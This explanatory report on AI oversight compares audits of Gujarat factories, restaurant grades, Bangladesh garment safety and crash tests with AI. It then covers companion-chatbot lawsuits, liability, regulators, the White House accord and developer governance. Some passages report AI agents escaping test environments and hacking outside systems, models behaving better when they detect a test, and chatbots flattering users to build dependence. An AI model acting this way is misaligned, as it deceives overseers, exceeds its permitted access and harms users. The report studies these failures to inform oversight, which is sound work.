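None of these measures made a company pay for the harm its system caused. Local Law 144 came closest because its audits could help rejected applicants sue, but this also gave employers a reason to hide them. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to send every audit to the enforcement agency, which would publish them all in one place. This would stop employers from withholding bad results, but they could still decide that the law doesn't apply to them, so the agency would also need the power to inspect companies that send it nothing.

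## What certification and inspection did in other industries

Inspectors visited factories, restaurants and car makers long before anyone audited hiring software, so there is more evidence about what inspection achieved in those industries. Four cases are particularly useful because each mostly concerns one condition: who pays the auditor, whether customers can see the result, whether a company's promise is binding, and whether a rating changes the design of a product.

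### Who pays: pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney smoke, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The rules looked strict because a plant couldn't keep the same audit firm for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who cheated.

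But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and hardly anyone checked the auditor's work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were presumably skipping measurements and making up the results.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that changed this arrangement for a random half of 473 plants. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to repeat a fifth of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least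 accurate earned 35,000.

Auditors under the old system reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the colleges' back-checks found 59 per cent of plants above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

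The new arrangement cut these false readings by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more honestly at the plants that hadn't hired them, so the improvement can't have come only from recruiting more honest auditors.

#### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new arrangement were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network the four researchers belong to, describes this as a 28 per cent cut in air and water pollutants, but only water pollution clearly fell. The share of readings within the legal limits did not clearly change either. The average also depends partly on a few very dirty plants, and it shrinks to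 between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, probably because they had the most to fear. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator responded with a closure warning or an order to cut off its power more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent for a plant just over the limit. The honest audits reduced pollution because they went to an agency that could shut a plant down and sometimes did. An AI audit that went to an agency without such powers would probably change much less, even if someone with no ties to the AI company paid for it.

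#### What the experiment leaves open

The researchers tested the reforms only as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but they didn't randomise the bonus. They argue that the reforms depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, for example, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. The experiment lasted only two years, and the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors over a longer period. About three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year, and the reforms didn't clearly change that.

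Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, though they warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

Gujarat's regulator approved a permanent version in 2012 but didn't put it into effect until January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a research funder that supported the study. Software now picks the auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. The change is small, but it is transformative by the four-question test because it takes a decision away from companies that profit from pollution and doesn't depend on their goodwill.

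Ten years later, in August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued the Environment Audit Rules, which require random assignment of auditors nationwide. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines, and they also mention audits that a project's owner assigns, which could let companies choose their auditors again. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in authority and transparency could also undermine the auditors' credibility.

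### Who sees the result: restaurant hygiene grades

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens over three evenings. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display a hygiene grade card in the window. Inspectors had been scoring the restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could now see the result.

Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that the restaurant grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5 per cent. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue was unrelated to its score. Afterwards, a restaurant with an A took in about 5 per cent more than it would have with a B. Inspectors might have just become more generous, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital records. They estimated that the cards cut hospital admissions for food-related illness by 20 per cent.

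Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grades. Officials and commentators cited the hospital finding in 61 per cent of the policy debates identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019). The finding did not hold up when the paper re-examined it with more data.

Southern California had one of the state's largest salmonella outbreaks in the years before the cards, and the main source seems to have been a single large egg ranch. Egg producers then adopted stricter safety measures, including testing and vaccination. Illness was already falling when the cards appeared, and it also fell in neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades. The table gives reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people.

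| Year | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles adopts grade cards) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues also applied Jin and Leslie's method to the rest of southern California, as if those counties had introduced cards in 1998. They found an apparent effect about as large as the one in Los Angeles. When they compared Los Angeles with those counties, the effect of the cards disappeared.

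In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) argued that illness fell much more in Los Angeles than in central and northern California. They accepted that the difference from the rest of southern California was insignificant, and suggested that the cards might have had benefits beyond the county. Restaurant chains could have spread those benefits by cleaning up all their kitchens at once. But the outbreak is a better explanation, because Ho and colleagues found no statistical sign of wider benefits, and it would be odd for the cards to have helped Orange County more than Los Angeles in their first year.

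Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. The cards may still have changed how restaurants and customers behaved, but there is no good evidence that they reduced hospital admissions.

Other cities had mixed results. Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions. In San Diego, nearly every restaurant got an A, so the grades gave customers little information. In New York, a good score didn't meaningfully predict how clean a restaurant would be later, and Ho found that disputes over grades drew inspectors away from more serious hazards. A later study of New York, *Is Public Grading Worth the Costs?*, found that restaurants complied better with food safety rules but found no clear gain in sales.

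The presentation of a score matters too. Dai and Luca (2020) worked with San Francisco and the review site Yelp to put hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. A conference version of their paper, *Digitizing Disclosure*, reports that posting the scores reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 per cent relative to other restaurants. A prominent warning reduced them by another 9 per cent and made a restaurant less likely to get a second warning.

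Diners have reason to care about hygiene because they eat the food. If Larkline had to publish a grade for how much sleep its users lose, those users might care, but Larkline's customers are the phone companies, whose managers' sleep isn't affected.

### Whether the promise binds: garment factories in Bangladesh

Before 2013, many Western clothing brands had codes of conduct for their suppliers in Bangladesh and relied on auditors to check compliance. These social audits mainly covered issues such as wages, working hours and child labour.

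On 23 April 2013, cracks appeared in Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka with five garment factories inside. The shops and the bank on the lower floors stayed closed the next day, but managers ordered the garment workers back in. The building collapsed and killed 1,134 people. Auditors had visited at least two of the factories under a European business scheme, but the scheme didn't require them to check whether the building was sound.

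Within weeks, a group of brands and two international union federations signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. It grew to cover more than 200 brands and about 1,600 factories. Engineers inspected the buildings and the Accord published their findings. Brands had to help make repairs affordable and stop buying from factories that refused to make them. Unions had as many seats as the brands on the governing committee, and they could take a brand to binding arbitration.

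They used this power in 2016 against two brands. Both brands settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs. By the four-question test, the Accord was transformative for building safety while it lasted, because it moved part of the cost to the brands and gave workers' representatives a way to enforce the agreement.

Several North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, set up their own programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which also sent engineers into factories and published results. Its members made commitments to one another, but no union was a party to them or could enforce them.

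By the end of 2018, both programmes reported that factories had repaired around nine in ten of the faults found in the first inspections. These similar figures are only weak evidence that the Accord's stronger legal commitments made little difference to repairs. Many factories supplied brands in both programmes, so pressure from the Accord would have helped the Alliance's figures too. Each programme could also drop factories that refused to make repairs, and both faced intense public attention after the collapse. The Accord's enforcement powers may matter more when public attention is lower and brands have less to fear from a scandal.

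The two programmes differed more in what came afterwards. The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, as planned, while many Accord brands signed further binding agreements, which now also cover factories in Pakistan. In Bangladesh, a new council took over the Accord's inspections in 2020. Factory owners hold a third of its seats, so they have more influence over the inspections than before.

A binding promise also covers only what it specifies. The Accord's inspections had not included boilers when one exploded in 2017 at a factory it had inspected, killing more than ten people.

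AI developers' promises have mostly been like the Alliance's or weaker. In 2026, Anthropic could withdraw its promise to stop training because nobody outside the company had the right to enforce it. If the promise had been in a contract with Anthropic's largest customers, they could have sued or demanded something in return for waiving it.

### Whether ratings change the design: crash tests

In 1965 the campaigner Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, an attack on American car makers. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) recount in *Unsafe at any AUC* that the industry preferred to blame crashes on isolated cases of bad driving. Congress passed a vehicle safety law in 1966, and the first federal standards took effect in 1968. That year a federal appeals court also let a driver sue General Motors over a design that had worsened his injuries but hadn't caused the crash.

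The US government began crash-testing cars for consumers in the late 1970s, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, began rating cars in the 1990s. The institute buys the cars it tests, so car makers can't choose a lenient tester.

In 2012 the institute added a test in which only the driver's-side quarter of a car's front hits a barrier at 40 miles an hour. No law required cars to pass it. Only three of the first 11 models did well. Manufacturers then strengthened dozens of models, most of which later earned better ratings. This is good evidence that a rating can change a design without a new law.

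The manufacturers also designed for the test. In 2016 the institute took seven small SUVs with its top rating for the driver's side and crashed them on the passenger's side. Only one did equally well. Some manufacturers had apparently strengthened the side that earned the rating and left passengers with less protection, which is close to what Burnat and Davidson call proxy compliance. The institute then started rating the passenger's side too. Similarly, if someone rated chatbots on how they treat tired users at midnight, Larkline might improve its conversations at midnight but not at three in the morning.

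The contribution of ratings to the overall improvement in car safety is harder to determine. The US road safety agency estimated that vehicle safety technologies saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. American law required belts in new cars from 1968, long before the ratings existed. But only about one in seven Americans wore them in the early 1980s, and use rose sharply after states began requiring it in 1984.

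The agency counted lives saved by a technology whether a company installed it by choice or because the law required it, so the estimate can't separate the law's effect from other influences. The effect of lawsuits is even harder to isolate, because they grew more common in the same decades as the standards. The safest conclusion is that ratings clearly changed some designs, but the largest single gain depended on laws about both cars and drivers.

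Becoming compulsory is one of the four routes by which a safety product might change an institution, and cars also show how slowly this can happen even after a product is available. General Motors sold about 10,000 cars with air bags in the mid-1970s, but the law didn't require air bags in every new car until the 1998 model year, after long resistance from the industry.

Ratings may do least for people who don't buy the product. For decades the US government's star ratings covered only the safety of people inside the car. US pedestrian deaths rose from about 4,100 in 2009 to more than 7,500 in 2022, and taller, heavier vehicles are one suspected cause. The main European programme has rated pedestrian protection since 1997, so ratings can cover people outside the car if the organisations that run them choose to.

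### What disasters suggest about organisations

Kroll and colleagues named their paper after Nader's book and the "area under the curve", a common measure of how accurately an AI model sorts cases. They argue, using disasters such as Chernobyl and the Challenger space shuttle, that people inside an organisation often knew about the danger beforehand but lacked the power or incentive to act.

Silicon Valley Bank's own stress test showed that rising interest rates could hurt it badly. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rising rates had reduced the value of its bonds, the losses set off a run on the bank and it collapsed. The test had found the problem, but the bank was willing to adjust the test until it passed, so a better test would not have helped.

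In a related failure, Boeing told regulators that a new system on the 737 MAX was safe because a similar one had performed well on a military tanker. The new version differed in important ways that Boeing didn't explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. Kroll and colleagues infer that a part that is safe in one setting can be dangerous in another. They criticise AI developers for treating filters and benchmark scores as proof that a whole system is safe.

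They object to such tools only when nobody has to act on the results. Companies that run large websites offer a better model, known as site reliability engineering. Managers agree in advance how much downtime they will tolerate. If a service exceeds that limit, the engineers can delay new features until it is reliable again. Managers can usually overrule the engineers but have to explain why afterwards.

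This arrangement works partly because downtime costs the company money. Kroll and colleagues think that outside forces such as regulation have to constrain a company when safety conflicts with its interests. Larkline would probably accept a strict limit on outages because it earns nothing while the chatbot is down, but it would have no such reason to accept a limit on lost sleep.

The paper's cases all ended badly, which limits what we can conclude from them. Plenty of organisations rush their work and ignore bad news without causing a disaster, and they are rarely written about. To find out how dangerous these habits are, researchers would also have to count the rushed projects that turned out fine.

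Gujarat, Los Angeles, Rana Plaza and the crash tests are a selected sample too. They became well known because of a striking result or a terrible accident, while inspection schemes that made little difference seldom attract researchers. The finding that made the hygiene grades famous was later discredited, which is a warning against relying on striking results. These cases can show how inspection might work and what can go wrong, but not how often it succeeds.

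### How AI differs

Kroll and colleagues object to treating AI as too new for older safety lessons to apply. They are probably right about organisations, since an AI developer can ignore bad news as easily as a bank can, but certification is harder to transfer to AI.

One reason is that AI systems change quickly. A Gujarat plant probably had much the same boilers and drains from one visit to the next, so three visits a year could reveal a lot. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that findings state the conditions they depend on and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold, and that the parts that change fastest be monitored continuously.

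Back-checks would also need adapting for AI. In Gujarat, a second team could return to the same pipe and measure the same pollutant with the same method. The nearest equivalent would be to rerun an auditor's tests on the same version of a model, which the developer would have to keep available. Gujarat's plants also knew when the auditor was coming and could have switched on their pollution controls for the day. An AI model that detects a test could similarly behave better during it, and making the audit unannounced might not prevent this.

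Harm from AI is also often harder to trace. Laboratories can identify salmonella, and investigators can sometimes trace it to a farm. If a Larkline user sleeps badly, the cause might be the chatbot, a new baby or a noisy neighbour. Even when the harm is obvious, people can dispute who is responsible. After one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the software had also failed to recognise her.

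It is difficult to find out which kind of audit works for leading AI developers because there are so few of them. Duflo and colleagues had 473 plants and dozens of audit firms. Suppose six AI developers joined a similar experiment and researchers gave three of them, chosen at random, centrally paid auditors. There are 20 ways to choose three companies from six, so even if the auditors had no effect, the three companies that got them would turn out to be the three safest one time in 20. Experiments would be much easier with the thousands of employers that use hiring software, so researchers could start there.

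Finally, all four industries learned from failures that left most people alive and able to improve the rules. Humans could not do that after an accident in which they permanently lost control of AI. Carmakers can wreck a car in a crash test and change next year's model. AI developers can also stage a dangerous situation in a closed environment, but such tests can go wrong, as in the Hugging Face breach, which began as one.

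## What happens when law or ownership changes the incentives

Companion chatbots have a much shorter history than cars, so it is easier to see which safeguards came before the lawsuits and which came after. They are also the closest real equivalent to Larkline's product.

### Deaths, lawsuits and safeguards

On Character.AI, people talk to characters that other users have created. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, took his own life in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google, which had rehired Character.AI's founders and licensed some of its technology. She alleged that Sewell had become emotionally dependent on one of the characters, as Dawn reports. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible, according to Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle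 lawsuits over teen suicides*.

| Date | Deaths and legal pressure | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Sewell Setzer dies | Character.AI later adds a message with a crisis line number |
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI and Google | Character.AI announces limits on sexual conversations with minors |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers and notices about time spent |
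| March 2025 | | Character.AI lets parents see how their children use it |
| April 2025 | Adam Raine dies | |
| May 2025 | A judge lets most of Garcia's claims proceed | |
| August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | OpenAI promises parental controls |
| September 2025 | The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) questions seven companies | OpenAI releases parental controls |
| October 2025 | California enacts SB 243, a law on companion chatbots | Character.AI announces a ban on open-ended chat for under-18s |
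| January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect | Character.AI and Google agree to settle |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI | |
| October 2026 | Eight more states sue OpenAI | |

The companies added the cheapest safeguards before the lawsuits. OpenAI says it has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond supportively. Character.AI added its crisis line message after Setzer's death but before his mother sued.

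More restrictive measures came later. Character.AI announced its limits on sexual conversations on the day Garcia sued, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. OpenAI promised parental controls on the day the Raines sued and released them about a month later.

Character.AI went much further by banning users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters from 25 November 2025, as Australia's eSafety Commissioner confirms. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that this affected about 10 per cent of the app's 20 million users. Character.AI explained that such conversations might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly", a weakness that Larkline's filter shares.

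### What the dates can prove

Dates can rule out some causes. Character.AI can't have designed its first limits in response to a lawsuit filed the same day, although it may have known that one was coming. Two senators announced a chatbot bill the day before the ban, too late to have been the main reason for it unless the company had advance notice.

The timing alone can't show which of several possible causes led to the ban. In the ten weeks before it, the Raines sued OpenAI, the FTC began its inquiry and California enacted SB 243. A new chief executive had also taken over at Character.AI in June.

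The company's own explanation helps only a little. It cited questions from regulators, but Futurism notes that the announcement mentioned neither the lawsuits nor any internal safety research. A company defending itself in court has good reason not to say that a lawsuit changed its product, so the omission is weak evidence that the lawsuits didn't matter. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) thought the timing suggested a legal motive.

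Comparing companies would give better evidence. The FTC questioned seven, and their responses differed. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reports that Meta planned controls that would let parents block its AI characters, while Character.AI stopped teenagers' conversations with its chatbots altogether. Character.AI faced several lawsuits over children and had little other business, so perhaps the lawsuits threatened it more. But it also had a younger audience than most, and we can't tell from one company's decision which difference mattered.

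Counting deaths would be difficult too. If two million people under 18 use a chatbot, and six in every 100,000 teenagers die by suicide each year, about 120 of the users would die by suicide in an ordinary year even if the chatbot had no effect. That number could easily vary by ten or more through chance, so ten deaths caused by the chatbot would be impossible to detect in the total. The conversations are better evidence of what happened to a particular child, and a trial would probably have made more of them public.

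### Whether long use still pays

According to Sacra, chatting on Character.AI is free, and most of the company's revenue comes from a $9.99 monthly subscription with faster responses and extra features. Subscribers pay the same however long they chat, but heavy users are presumably more likely to subscribe and less likely to cancel. Sacra also describes how the supply of new characters keeps people on the app longer. Sherwood News gives figures for the US website that come to 26 visits a month of about 18 minutes each, or nearly eight hours in total.

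The ban ended most of what the company could earn from long conversations with minors it could identify, but didn't change what it earns from adults. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, told Nolan that the design features behind emotional dependence remained for both adults and children.

It is also unclear how much income the ban cost the company. Teenagers may be less likely than adults to pay for a subscription, and Dataconomy (2025) reports that use by under-18s had already fallen noticeably after earlier safeguards. The ban was still a much larger concession than a crisis line message. But it remains the company's decision, so a future chief executive could reverse it if the legal pressure eased.

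**SB 243** is harder to reverse. It requires companies that offer companion chatbots in California to have and publish a procedure for handling conversations about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. When a company knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must suggest a break at least every three hours. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

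Larkline's filter would satisfy much of SB 243. By the four-question test, the law is modestly transformative for self-harm, because it gives injured users a legal claim that doesn't depend on Larkline's goodwill. It does much less about lost sleep. A user who talks for 40 hours a month averages 80 minutes a day, so even a minor would rarely get a reminder.

An earlier draft of SB 243 was closer to what Larkline's sleepless users need. It would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging greater use, and to submit to regular outside audits. Legislators removed both provisions before passing the bill. The final law mostly requires features that companies could add without changing how they make money.

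### Making companies pay

Liability could cover more than a list of required features, because a company pays for the harm whichever feature caused it, but this depends on what courts accept. In Garcia's case, the judge treated the app as a product for some of the claims and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Both rulings made it easier for other families to sue.

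The settlement in January 2026 ended the case before a jury could decide whether the chatbot's design had caused a death. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise their agreement. The defendants also settled four other cases, according to ABC17 News. They did not admit liability or disclose the terms, so other chatbot companies learned that such a claim can cost them money but not how much.

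The next group of lawsuits addresses prolonged use more directly. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 complaints filed over two days in October, eight of them by state attorneys general. The states argue that some of OpenAI's models flattered users and imitated human emotion, and that OpenAI used this to increase engagement and build dependence. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several private plaintiffs, filed one of the other complaints, over the death of a 15-year-old.

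The states' main accusation is that OpenAI falsely claimed its products were safe. They cite safeguards that are easy to get around, an unfulfilled promise to devote more computing power to safety research, and the app's age rating. If they win, safetywashing will become more expensive. But a company can comply with a law against false claims by making fewer claims. Larkline could delete "safe for your wellbeing" from its advertisements and keep the sadder goodbye, unless a court also found the design unlawful.

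Legislators have proposed clearer rules. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court over defective designs or missing warnings. In Europe, a revised product liability directive is due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. Under certain conditions, a court can presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm if the victim faces excessive technical difficulty in proving it. The directive should help some of Larkline's users, but perhaps not those whose only harm is tiredness.

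None of this solves the problem of disasters that would bankrupt the company. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes charging companies for such risks before a disaster happens. When a company's AI causes a smaller harm that could have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the risk the company had taken.

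The developer in the earlier insurance example is worth $5 billion and has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage. Its owners ignore $45 million of the expected damage a year because they can't lose more than the company is worth. Suppose it also has a one in 20 chance each year of a smaller accident that reveals the same danger. Punitive damages of $900 million for the smaller accident, which the company could afford to pay, would make up the difference, since a twentieth of $900 million is $45 million.

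This works only if the precautions that prevent the small accident also prevent the large one. Otherwise, a developer might spend its money on avoiding embarrassing accidents. The court would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and a jury might be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

### Regulators who can investigate

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In its 2025 inquiry into chatbots, it asked the seven companies, among other things, how they make money from users' engagement. Although the inquiry was a study rather than a prosecution, Character.AI cited regulators' questions when it announced its ban. An inquiry may therefore affect a company before the regulator finds any wrongdoing.

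The second inquiry began in the summer of 2026 and concerns Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations, and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios later reported that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

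The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act. It more often obtains an order, typically for 20 years, and can seek penalties if the company violates it. Such an order would probably outlast several chief executives. It could cover product design as well as advertising if the FTC showed that the design was unfair to consumers. Consumer law applies less clearly to people who never use the product, such as the owners of a computer system that an AI agent breaks into.

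The European Commission has more direct powers over the companies that make general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Restricting sales may be the stronger threat, since a company could treat a 3 per cent fine as a cost of doing business but would lose all European income from a model it could not sell there.

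Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. OpenAI's case was the Hugging Face breach. According to The Next Web, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies by mid-October how they test and contain their models.

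The AI Act may not cover the tests under investigation. It generally exempts research and testing before a company puts a model on the market, and some lawyers argue that the exemption applies here. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act has a similar gap. Both reflect an assumption that AI becomes dangerous when a company sells it, which was more reasonable when models couldn't break out of a test. If the Commission fines either company anyway, the courts will probably have to decide how far the exemption extends.

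### The White House accord

The US government sought promises from companies while European officials were asking questions. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds. An outside auditor assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

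The second and fourth layers could matter inside a company. In the disasters that Kroll and colleagues studied, people often knew of a danger but couldn't get anyone with power to act. A board committee that hears directly from auditors would give such people another way to reach someone who can act, if its members are willing to overrule the chief executive.

However, the accord gives no power to anyone outside the AI companies. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord sets no penalties, and Gan notes that it doesn't require companies to publish what the auditors find. No union, customer or victim can enforce it, whereas the Accord that clothing brands signed in Bangladesh let unions take a brand to arbitration. By the four-question test, the AI accord is an incremental change.

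It could still lead to a larger one. Its text allows that turning the measures into law may make sense, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were already "accepting responsibility". A legislator could take either view as a reason to vote for or against a stricter law.

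The accord has already created interest in auditing. In *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*, Smith, Link and colleagues (2026) encourage directors to oversee AI more actively. They write for EY, an accounting firm that could sell the audits.

### Attempts to end the race

All the measures so far are meant to change the terms on which private companies compete to build more capable AI. Two recent efforts oppose that competition itself.

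The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. In Mahoney and Thelen's terms, the ban would be displacement because new rules would replace the freedom to build such systems.

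The bill hasn't become law. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that the precursor traits would cover systems people already use. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress. It should attract more support, but officials would still have to decide when a company's use of AI to write its own code counts as AI building better AI.

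The second effort uses existing law, which Mahoney and Thelen would call conversion. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to stop further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

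The lawsuit faces serious obstacles. Private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law generally have to show that they have lost money or property, which is hard when the main harm is a future catastrophe. A judge may also think that a decision of this size belongs to a legislature. Even if the lawsuit fails, it could make executives more careful about what they say in public. But they can't stay silent about important risks, because companies that sell shares have to disclose them. Anthropic, for example, warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus.

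Gan's model gives some support to the idea behind both efforts. If the three developers in the model still worked separately but gained nothing by finishing ahead of one another, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 per cent, or from 25 to about 10 per cent in a version where the race starts out less dangerous. These results assume that this gain disappears for everyone, which a ban in one country or a court order against five companies wouldn't achieve.

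### Who controls the developer

Ownership can also change incentives, because an owner who cares about safety can refuse a profitable plan that no law forbids. Anthropic and OpenAI both have structures that are supposed to allow this.

Anthropic set out its structure in the filing for its sale of shares in October 2026, according to Fortune. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders own a holding company whose single share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else. Public shareholders therefore have almost no control, even though they own much of the company. The founders can give away most of their wealth, as they have pledged to do, without losing that vote. Their control ends if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days.

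The trust and the founders' share protect against different people. The founders' share stops investors from forcing out managers they consider too cautious, but it doesn't protect against the founders, some of whom run the company. The trust could provide that protection by replacing directors, and the new directors could dismiss the chief executive. But the trust's power can be amended, so the protection depends on how difficult the rules make it to amend.

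OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the for-profit company's directors and can remove them, and held about 26 per cent of its shares at the time. A committee of the foundation can require safety measures and stop the release of a model. OpenAI also promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware, among other things, that directors would consider only the company's mission when deciding safety questions. Unlike the founders' share at Anthropic, these commitments give public officials some means of holding the company to its promises.

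| | What it can block | Main weakness | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | Managers' plans, by changing the board | Others may be able to amend its powers | No known case of blocking a release or training run |
| Anthropic's founders' share | Shareholders' attempts to change course | The founders also manage the company | No known public vote that it decided |
| OpenAI Foundation | Releases, through its safety committee; directors, by removing them | Began with nearly the same directors as the company it oversees | No known case of blocking a release |

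These bodies could be useful despite the lack of known cases. Managers may drop a plan because they expect the trustees to object, and outsiders would never hear about it. But in February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training, and the trust didn't prevent it. If a body like this never visibly disagrees with managers, outsiders can't tell whether it influences them or just goes along with them.

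In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without consulting investors. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it couldn't run the company without the employees, many of whom owned shares whose value depended on Altman's plans. The same could happen at Anthropic, regardless of its charter.

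Another weakness is the foundation committee's access to information. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is accurate, either the warnings didn't reach the committee or it didn't act on them in time.

Keeping control of a company also doesn't remove its need for money. Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". At the same time, it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who can influence a company by refusing to invest. Anthropic's shareholders can't outvote its founders, but they can sell their shares, and a falling share price makes it harder to raise money and keep staff.

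Even a board that got everything right would control only one company. In Gan's model, if one of three developers almost stops its research on more capable AI, the other two cut the share of computing power they use for it only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. If a rule held all three to the first developer's low share, the probability would fall to 6 per cent.

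### Objections to changing the incentives

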